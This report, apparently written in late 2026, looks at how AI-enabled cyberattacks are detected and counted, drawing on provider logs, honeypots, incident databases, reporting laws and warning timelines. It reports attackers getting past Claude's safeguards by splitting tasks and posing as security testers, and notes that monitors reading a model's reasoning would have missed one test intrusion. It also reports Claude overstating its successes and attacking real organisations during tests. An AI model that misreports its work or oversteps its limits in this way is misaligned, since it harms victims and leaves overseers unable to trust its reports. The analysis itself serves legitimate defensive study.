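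That gives decoys a possible advantage over signs in ordinary logs. A programmer can remove the word "artex" from a tool once, and everyone who downloads the new version benefits. Preparing an agent for every task an unfamiliar server might reasonably demand is harder, and the agents in the lying experiment kept much of their writing style even while they hid their names. I expect varied decoys to stay useful for longer than a published list of signs, but nobody has yet shown this against real attackers. A decoy network run for the public could test this by leaving some decoys unchanged for a year while replacing the rest every few weeks. If the new ones still caught agents after the old ones stopped, attackers would probably have learned to recognise the old ones.

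## What do AI companies see, and what do they disclose?

An AI provider has an attacking agent's instructions because the attacker sent them to the provider's servers, whereas a honeypot has to trick the agent into revealing itself. When the agent runs a command on a victim's machine, it usually sends the output back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The provider's log can therefore contain the instruction to search for valuable data, the model's choice of database to open, and some of the stolen data.

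That is why a matching log is enough to confirm the AI's part in a break-in, while a victim's records usually only suggest it.

### From a flagged request to a public report

Customers of a large provider send far more requests than its staff could read, so classifiers screen them first. These are programs trained on examples to sort text into categories such as ordinary programming or probable malware. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that on Anthropic's most capable models, classifiers immediately block requests for ransomware or mass data theft. Many other requests could come from either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic handles the riskier ones through a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models for such work.

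Blocking a request doesn't reveal what else the customer is doing, so Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates suspicious accounts, works out which belong to the same operation, and closes them. It may also warn the organisations under attack, pass information to the authorities and other companies, and publish a report. Published reports leave out some abuse because classifiers miss some of it, investigators can't examine everything, and the company decides which findings to make public.

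### The campaign that used Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail the campaign against some 30 organisations. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity by a group that it believes with high confidence was backed by the Chinese state. The group had built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

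This worked for a while. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, so it seems to have noticed the attack from the pattern of activity over time rather than from any single task. The report gives no date for the campaign's start, so outsiders can't tell how long the group went unnoticed.

The logs show how the group divided the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The operator made perhaps four to six such decisions in each attack. Claude also took in far more text than it wrote, which Anthropic treats as a sign that it was analysing stolen data. The logs also show when the operators worked. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*,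 they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic counted this schedule as minor evidence of who they were, alongside their choice of targets and similarities to earlier Chinese operations.

The logs were less reliable about whether attacks succeeded. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated what it had achieved, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. An investigator who relied on Claude's reports alone would have counted too many successes. A provider's log is therefore excellent evidence that a model worked on an attack, but the victim may have to establish whether the attack succeeded.

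Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations "as appropriate". It published its findings on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the group. Its summary initially said the attack made thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, but it is far lower, and readers had no way to check the figure.

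### What outsiders couldn't check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, defenders can't tell whether they were victims of the same campaign. Murray contrasts the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

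Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it has agreements with. Sharing them privately makes some sense, because attackers also read public lists. But a small hospital is unlikely to have such an agreement, and Anthropic could warn only the targets it found in its own logs. If the group had also attacked organisations without using Claude, a public list might have been the only warning those organisations received.

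Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wanted to know which tasks the AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in and where the model had failed. The answers would help to establish how large the AI's role was. Klein's own comments make it seem somewhat smaller. People built the framework, which was the hardest part, and a person reviewed Claude's findings before it went on to test a target's defences. The figure of 80 to 90% describes the tactical work during the attacks and appears to leave out building the framework. Even so, Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten without the AI.

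Others doubted Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". Anthropic did use the report to argue that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence. But it also disclosed that spies had used Claude against governments after telling it a fairly simple lie, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

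MITRE's catalogue of attacks now lists the campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*. The entry relies on Anthropic's report, which it cites, so the two are not independent sources.

### From single cases to counts

Anthropic has also published something closer to surveillance data. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK list. They recorded 13,873 observations across 482 techniques.

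Most of these customers wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. The number of attacks could be well below 832, because writing malware is not in itself an attack, as with VoidLink, or well above it, because one account can attack many organisations.

The 832 accounts are not a representative sample of people who misuse Claude either. Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because their records were detailed enough to match to the list. A careful attacker who asked for a few innocent-looking pieces of code would probably have left too little detail, even if Anthropic had caught them.

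Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers increasingly use AI for dangerous work inside networks, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

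There are other reasons to be cautious about the change in risk scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques hardly changed. If many scores lie near the boundary between low and medium, a small shift could move many accounts across it. The score also draws on Anthropic's own classifiers, so an improved classifier might raise scores even if attackers' behavior stayed the same. Requests for help exploring accounts inside a network did rise by 8.9%, and requests for help developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. These changes are in the direction Guru and colleagues describe, but they are much smaller than the change in risk scores.

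Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) returns to individual cases. The company says that these aren't typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones from the previous eight months. One is a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote the malware until they didn't. A victim might find one version in its logs, but couldn't tell from them that an AI was producing the next. The report also includes indicators of compromise, which the critics had asked for ten months earlier.

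AI companies with other lines of business can combine their models' logs with other evidence. Google, for instance, compares Gemini's logs with malware from real incidents, as *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes, and can sometimes see both what an attacker asked for and what reached the victim. In October 2026 Microsoft, which also sells security software and cloud computing, linked the ConnectWise compromise to ARTEX and to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, according to *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026). Vehent also reports that CrowdStrike identified ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial institutions and recovered configuration files and session histories from the operators' own servers. Such files can contain much of the same information as a provider's log.

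OpenAI drew on a customer's account for its evidence about the Mexican campaign, but its disclosure about Hugging Face involved no customer.

### Intrusions that began as tests

That disclosure, on 21 July 2026, led Anthropic to search its own records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations.

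In each case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but the environment, run by an outside contractor, was connected by mistake. In one test, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database of several hundred records. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. In the third, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding the company was real.

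Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had held the evidence, in complete transcripts, since at least April, but nobody had looked for it.

The July search, which relied on AI agents to go through the transcripts, also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. The intrusion was in a set of tests that the search had left out and that turned out to have had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

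| Intrusion during a test | When it happened | When the AI company found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | July 2026 | July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three Anthropic incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September |

Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, but Anthropic found its cases only because another company's disclosure prompted it to look. Outside testers can also reveal such incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google have also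 disclosed intrusions during tests.

A fast report is useful for warning people, but its explanation of the causes may need to change. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them. In July, it described them mainly as operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. By September, after closer study, Anthropic considered this explanation too generous. Claude had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and the company said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed.

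The September study also tested whether automated monitors would have detected the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Detection is easier to fool if it depends on the suspect's account of the situation. The Chinese operators had exploited a similar weakness when they told Claude that they were security testers.

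These delays are not a fair measure of how reliably a provider detects abuse by its customers, because the test models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products. The company says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. But the incidents do show that a company can have a complete log without having read it.

### What the logs leave out

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a prominent American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She told CyberScoop that they may have wanted the publicity. A simpler possibility is that Claude was the best tool available and the hackers accepted the risk. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave commercial providers once open-weight models offer comparable value or safeguards become too inconvenient.

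Some attackers have already left the AI companies' services. Check Point Research quotes a user on a criminal forum who advises others to run open-weight models themselves to avoid monitoring. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI.

The most detailed public evidence for the FBI's finding that ARTEX attackers favour DeepSeek's Flash models comes from Check Point. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found 1,608 live ARTEX consoles, ten of which were misconfigured and exposed their entire databases. Chinese models, especially the Flash family, were the most common on these ten, while three had American models set up. The FBI's notice came out four days after Gibson's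 article and describes the same pattern, so it may rest partly on the same ten consoles.

The ten consoles aren't a random sample, because their owners had all made an unusually serious mistake. Even if they were, three in ten would be compatible with American models on anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all live consoles (a 95% confidence interval). The population has also grown. By December, researchers had counted 8,427 exposed consoles by internet address, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). It is reasonable to believe that DeepSeek's models are popular with ARTEX users, but these ten consoles aren't enough to estimate a percentage.

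The ten databases show more about how people use the tool. In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operator set 292 goals and the agents exchanged 400,791 messages with no further instructions. The campaign earned nothing, partly because the agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. These errors resemble Claude's false reports of working passwords, and suggest that an agent's own records are unreliable for counting successes, whoever holds the records.

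The databases also recorded an operator switching to more permissive Chinese models after safeguards interrupted their use of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. To Anthropic, the abuse would have appeared to stop, although the attacks could continue with other models. This is only one example, but it shows how a provider could report less misuse after improving its safeguards even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

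DeepSeek also sells access to its models on its own servers. Some ARTEX operators may use that service instead of running the models privately, in which case DeepSeek could hold detailed records of what they did. Those records would be little help to American investigators because, according to Egan and Nie, the US government cannot cooperate with the Chinese companies that develop these models, though it can with American ones. The same problem arises with any provider, in any country, that doesn't publish or share what its logs contain.

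Attackers can also spread their work across models. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's account of a Chinese-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. The group relied mainly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. That model's provider may have logs of its part of the campaign, but these might look like unrelated technical requests. Check Point Research has seen more advanced attackers combine commercial and open models and break tasks into smaller requests that seem less risky.

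When access is stolen or resold, the provider associates the requests with the wrong person. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The company's ordinary activity on the account could have helped to hide the attacks. An illegal reseller might pass requests from dozens of buyers through one account, so counting accounts would not give the number of attackers.

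### Voluntary reports and legal duties

Commercial interests can distort these reports in either direction, since a dramatic case attracts attention and a failed safeguard is embarrassing. Anthropic has published some things it could easily have kept quiet, including intrusions the victims hadn't noticed and the admission that its first explanation was wrong. This makes the reports more credible as accounts of particular events, but they still aren't a fair sample, since the company chooses which customers' crimes to describe.

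A company that reports misuse openly will look worse than one that says nothing. Published cases might suggest that attackers favour Claude, while the exposed ARTEX consoles suggest that many prefer DeepSeek. Both sources are useful, but neither can show which model attackers use most. Provider reports are still the best regular source on what a model did during a particular attack, because the alternative is usually to wait until an attacker leaves a server exposed.

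The law does little to make the sample more complete. The main American law on reporting cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, requires organisations in critical sectors to report incidents to the government within 72 hours. The duty falls on the organisation under attack, so a provider that discovers a customer attacking someone else has no obvious obligation under it. A separate 2015 law encourages companies to share information about threats by protecting them from liability, but does not require them to share it. When Egan and Nie wrote in February, Congress had extended that law only until September 2026.

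AI developers have some reporting duties of their own. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws mainly cover severe outcomes, such as deaths. A provider that closed an account for writing malware, without knowing whether anyone had used the malware, would probably not have to report the case under either law.

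## What do incident databases and mandatory reports add?

If a journalist writes about a cyberattack on a hospital and mentions AI, someone may add the story to a public database of AI incidents. Anyone can count the entries in these databases, but they cover only attacks that made the news or that someone chose to submit. The hospital may also have to report the attack to a government. These mandatory reports can include attacks that were never made public, but governments usually keep them confidential, so outsiders learn only what officials publish about them.

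### How an attack gets into a public collection

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on people to report and review incidents. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article. Editors decide whether it describes a new event and group all reports about the same event under one numbered incident. An event qualifies if an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, so the database can include self-driving car crashes, frauds that use cloned voices, and cyberattacks.

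The editors can check that an article makes an allegation, but they can't examine the victim's logs to confirm it. In 2024, people who work on the database reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, harm and technical details is unavoidable. Grouping articles by event limits duplicates, but someone still has to decide what counts as one event. The editors could reasonably record the Mexican campaign as a single incident, even though it reached nine agencies.

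The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies more on software, which collects news articles, uses AI models to pick out those that seem to describe harm from AI, and groups those that seem to be about the same event. The OECD calls an event an incident if AI has already contributed to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could.

Organisations submit their own incidents to MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which began in 2024, so an entry can come from someone who has seen the evidence rather than from news reports. MITRE anonymises the incidents and shares them with a group of trusted contributors. But the project grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so a hospital that an AI agent had broken into might not think to use it.

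### When the thing counted is a news story

*AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*, an entry dated 3 August 2026 in the OECD's incident monitor, covers an annual report from the security company CrowdStrike rather than a particular attack. The report describes activity by several groups, including some that work for China and North Korea, but the monitor records all of it as one incident.

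The entry also combines attackers who used AI with attackers who tampered with AI software, two groups that Sophos warned against adding together. Its summary and the explanation of its classification are both labeled "AI generated". According to the explanation, the attackers' actions "can lead to harm", which would make them a hazard, but they are then classified as an incident because of "realized harm". The entry lists detecting anomalies as one of the AI system's tasks, which sounds more like a security company's product than an attacker's tool, and gives no reason for the choice.

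Suppose, for example, that AI agents break into three companies in March. Journalists report on one break-in and later on a lawsuit over it, and the software records the two stories as separate events. In August, a security company describes all three attacks in its annual report, which the software records as one more event. The monitor now has three entries for three attacks, but only by coincidence. The attack that journalists covered appears in all three entries, while the other two appear only in the August entry, which is dated five months too late.

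Such a count relies on poor data, and its unrepresentative coverage is probably a bigger problem. Journalists are more likely to write about a government ministry or a famous company than about a dental practice, and they need a source who will talk. Entries can also be less cautious than the original investigators were, as the monitor's entry on the Amazon cloud intrusion was.

These collections are more useful as lists of leads. An analyst could follow the links to the original investigations and keep only the incidents that meet a case definition. For example, the CrowdStrike entry links to a report that may contain dozens of usable cases, although the entry itself isn't one.

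### What the law requires in late 2026

Mandatory reports could avoid some of these problems, because victims provide the information themselves and must report whether or not journalists are interested. In the United States, however, the 72-hour reporting deadline in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) depends on a rule that CISA has not yet issued. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the agency proposed a version in April 2024, missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish it, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026 for review, where it remained in November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else does so voluntarily.

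Nobody outside the government knows exactly what the final rule contains. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley, lists matters that companies might still try to influence, including what a report must contain and which organisations the rule covers. The 2024 proposal is the best available guide, but CISA may have changed it a good deal.

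*US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* (White, 2026) describes a congressional hearing on 2 December where the delay came up. Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the subcommittee that until CIRCIA takes effect, private-sector incidents might be reported only "in some soda straw way". Congress has already passed a law on this subject, but the rule needed to implement it is still missing.

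The EU is further ahead. Its NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport, though it works through national laws, which many countries were late in passing. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. These stages suit evidence about AI, which often arrives late. A victim like Hugging Face, which had to wait for OpenAI to identify the models, could name them in a final report but not in an early warning.

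Other laws require AI developers to report incidents. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similarly high threshold, and New York's governor signed a comparable law in December 2025.

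| Law | Who reports | First deadline | Does the report record that an AI was involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIRCIA (US)** | Organisations in critical sectors | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; not yet in force | No specific item in summaries of the proposal |
| **NIS2 (EU)** | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident | The directive doesn't require it |
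| **AI Act (EU)** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Yes, since the duty concerns the provider's own model |
| **California's 2025 law** | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, for the same reason |

Victims don't have to report AI use under the laws that cover the most attacks, and very few attacks fall under the laws about AI. Claude's attempt to get into the control systems of the Monterrey water utility failed, so it disrupted nothing and would not have met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The utility could report the break-in under a law like CIRCIA, but it would not have to mention Claude, even if it knew Claude had been used.

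### Could a victim say whether an AI was involved?

CISA replaced its voluntary reporting form on 9 November. The agency removed duplicate questions and now asks more specific ones, so that analysts can recognise when attacks on different organisations belong to one campaign (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering information. Victims indicate whether the incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider, and describe what they observed using terms from MITRE's ATT&CK list.

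Shared terms should improve data quality, because analysts can compare two reports only if "stole a password" means the same thing in both. But they may do little to improve counts of AI-enabled attacks. Neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino mentions a question about AI on the form, and as of June, ATT&CK had no entry for a model choosing its next step. A victim could therefore describe every step of an agent's attack correctly without reporting that an AI agent was involved.

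Other instructions have the same gap. CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, which predates the new form, warns that AI can make attacks faster and easier. Its list of useful information includes the weaknesses exploited, the intruder's techniques and how the victim discovered the incident, but not signs of AI. Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way*, a law firm's summary of the CIRCIA proposal, likewise mentions tactics, a timeline and the effect on operations. A victim who knows the attacker used AI could report it under tactics, but an analyst would have to read the descriptions to find it.

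If incident report forms asked "Was AI involved?", most victims would have to answer "unknown" or guess, although Hugging Face could have answered "yes" within days. News coverage would probably influence the guesses, so more victims would blame AI for a fast attack in the weeks after an FBI warning about ARTEX.

Victims could more easily report what they saw. CISA might ask whether the word "artex" appeared in a log, whether an AI company had contacted the organisation about the attack, and whether anyone had recovered an agent's files. Its analysts could then grade every case by a single definition, and regrade old cases if the definition changed. These questions would add little time to a 30-minute form, and a blank answer would at least show which records the victim had kept.

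Reports also have to be easy to correct. CISA encourages victims to report immediately and add information later, and those who sign in can return to a submitted report. Under the CIRCIA proposal, organisations would have to file a supplemental report when they learned significant new information. A letter from an AI provider confirming that its model had carried out the attack might not qualify if CISA regarded AI involvement as a minor detail, so the agency would need to state that such confirmation requires a supplemental report.

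### Which attacks the reports would leave out

CISA's proposed rule would cover far more organisations than any security company has as customers. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* estimates that it would cover 316,244 organisations across 16 sectors. Their reports would still be an uneven sample of attacks, mainly because of how CISA proposes to define an incident.

Under the proposal, an event would count only if it actually endangered a system or the information on it, so most failed attempts would be excluded. It would also have to be "substantial", meaning that it caused a serious loss of data or access, affected safety, or disrupted the organisation's work. Unauthorised access alone would meet this second condition if the intruder got in through a compromised cloud company, another outside service provider or the supply chain.

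A victim would have to report an agent that entered its network through a compromised supplier, as the intruders did in the ConnectWise case, even if the agent only looked around and left. The victim might not have to report the same intrusion if the agent had guessed a password. Taken at face value, the reports would therefore overstate the share of attacks that come through suppliers. AI-enabled attacks may be especially prone to this distortion, since frameworks let one operator try many organisations and some of those attempts will achieve nothing.

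The proposal handles one source of false alarms well by excluding incidents caused in good faith at the request of the system's owner. A hired tester running ARTEX, for example, would not generate a report. Researchers who count ARTEX consoles from outside cannot exclude testers this way.

State and local governments would have the same reporting duty as companies, but CISA could not enforce it against them. This gap matters because attackers have already used AI against state agencies. Smaller organisations outside the rule could report voluntarily, but they are the least likely to have staff who know how to do so.

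Duplicates are a problem here too, because a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Until agencies use a common identifier for each incident, anyone who adds up their totals risks counting the same attack several times. Removing victims' names before sharing the reports protects the victims but makes duplicates harder to find.

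### Why companies hesitate, and the law that reassures them

The accuracy of all these reports depends on how willing companies are to make them, which the CDC's guidelines call acceptability. Egan and Nie write that companies fear liability or regulatory action if they share details of AI-enabled attacks or of failures in their own systems. A legal duty makes a company file a report, but a cautious lawyer can still cut it to the minimum, and details about AI are easy to leave out when nobody has asked for them.

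CIRCIA addresses part of this fear. Its reports are exempt from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. State and local regulators generally can't act against a company using information from a report unless they also learn it elsewhere. These protections should make reports franker, but the freedom-of-information exemption also prevents outsiders from checking the government's figures against the underlying cases, which they can do with a public database. Once the system is running, the Act requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter, which could include a count of AI-enabled attacks if the agency collected the information.

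Voluntary sharing depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency with the same initials. The law shields companies from liability for sharing information and keeps what they share confidential. For example, CIRCIA wouldn't require Anthropic to pass on the addresses of an attacker's servers, but CISA 2015 would reduce the legal risk if the company chose to.

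The cyber threat-sharing law was due to expire in September 2026, but Congress extended it until 11 December in a temporary spending bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. A House bill introduced on 8 December would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again, as Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

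Few people in the debate openly want the law to lapse. The White House supports a long renewal, and *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal. The obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026). Paul is about to leave his post as chair.

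Industry groups and federal officials warn that a lapse in the law would discourage companies from sharing. This is plausible, but business groups would want protection from lawsuits whether or not it improved sharing. Matishak notes that the law has lapsed a handful of times in the past two years, and The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, mentions one lapse during the 2025 government shutdown. To test the warning, CISA could compare how much companies shared before, during and after each lapse. Lapses outside a shutdown would give clearer evidence, since the agency had fewer staff to receive reports during the shutdown.

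Repeated short renewals may discourage regular reporting even if the law never lapses again. A provider that wants to send the government regular data on misuse has to negotiate agreements, build software and train staff, and it has less reason to do so if the legal protection might end in a few months. It can still pass on urgent warnings one at a time, but surveillance also requires routine reports, including those from months when nothing unusual happened.

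## How early could each signal give warning?

A warning helps only if someone can still act on it. The FBI published its first alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026 and wrote that attackers had been using the framework since at least August. The alert therefore came at least 74 days after the misuse began, counting from 31 August. Some of the intrusions took less than three hours.

One victim had three hours to notice an intruder, and everyone else waited 74 days for a national warning. To shorten either delay, an agency has to know which steps took the time.

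### Ten steps from exposure to action

Buehler and colleagues measure how quickly a system detects an outbreak by starting the clock at exposure and stopping it when officials intervene. Their ten milestones have rough equivalents for an AI-enabled attack:

| | Outbreak | AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone is exposed to a disease | An agent starts probing a network |
| 2 | Symptoms begin | The agent does something visible, such as failing to log in hundreds of times |
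| 3 | The patient buys medicine or sees a doctor | A program or an employee reacts to the activity |
| 4 | A shop or clinic records the visit | A log records the activity |
| 5 | The shop or clinic prepares its data | The victim or its security company gathers logs from many machines |
| 6 | The data reach the health department | Someone reports the attack to an agency or shares the logs |
| 7 | Software looks for unusual patterns | Analysts compare the attack with others |
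| 8 | The software raises an alert | Someone flags a likely AI-enabled campaign |
| 9 | Officials start an investigation | Investigators look for more evidence, such as the attacker's files |
| 10 | Officials act to limit the outbreak | An agency warns others, and they close the holes |

Outbreak detection can lose days near the start because patients may wait to see a doctor, and there is nothing to record until they do. A computer can log a failed login as it happens, so an attack may pass through steps 2 to 4 in under a second. The long delays come later, when someone must recognise what the log means and decide to tell anyone else.

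Some of these delays are easy to fix. A company that sends its data once a week, or runs its detection program once a day, can do so more often. The delay before a victim reports an attack is harder to shorten, and adding more sources of data doesn't always help. Buehler and colleagues warn that interpreting several systems at once can use up the time the extra data saved.

Buehler and colleagues measure delays from exposure so that they can fairly compare data sources that detect an illness at different stages. The start of a cyberattack is often unknown or unpublished, and many public accounts give only the date of discovery. A lag measured from discovery leaves out the time the intruder went unnoticed. They accept that nobody can measure every milestone exactly, and consider it enough to measure the same intervals consistently.

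Public health also has a benchmark for outbreaks, called 7-1-7. A country should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authorities and start investigating within 1 day, and complete the first essential response measures within another 7. Fifteen days would be far too slow for a three-hour intrusion, but the benchmark is a reasonable standard for noticing that attackers have taken up a new tool.

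### ARTEX from release to warning

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The developer publishes ARTEX on GitHub |
| August | Earliest malicious use known to the FBI |
| Late September to early October | An attacker breaches South Korean financial institutions |
| 7 October | CrowdStrike reports the South Korean attacks |
| 8 October | The developer withdraws ARTEX |
| 15 October | Attackers turn to ConnectWise's backup service |
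| 21 October | Microsoft links the ConnectWise attack to ARTEX |
| 22 October | The European Commission detects an attack |
| 13 November | The FBI issues its first alert |
| 19 November | The Commission publicly confirms its attack |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
| 5 December | The FBI updates its warning |

The July date comes from the FBI. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, says the tool was released in August. If so, criminals may have adopted it within days.

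The earliest known public report of misuse is CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). If the misuse began in August, the report came 37 to 67 days later, and the FBI's alert followed 37 days after that. So at least half of the time between the start of the misuse and the FBI's alert had passed before anyone published anything. The delay before CrowdStrike's report was five to nine times the week that 7-1-7 allows for detection, although someone may have spotted the misuse earlier without disclosing it.

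The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to late September and early October, so CrowdStrike's report came out within about two weeks of the first one. By then, the attacker had stolen personal information about some 67,000 people, according to the FBI.

The developer withdrew ARTEX the next day and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Withdrawing it so quickly achieved little because other people had copies. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, interviewed several people who were still distributing the tool in late November. ThreatBook had the same problem with CyberStrikeAI, another AI testing tool that attackers had abused. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent versions stayed online after the company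 discontinued its own version.

The ConnectWise attack moved through the milestones much faster. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the attackers turned to ConnectWise on 15 October and that the company temporarily shut down services two days later. Microsoft published its findings four days after that, in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The whole sequence took six days, so it would meet the 7-1-7 standard for detection even if detection were dated to the public report.

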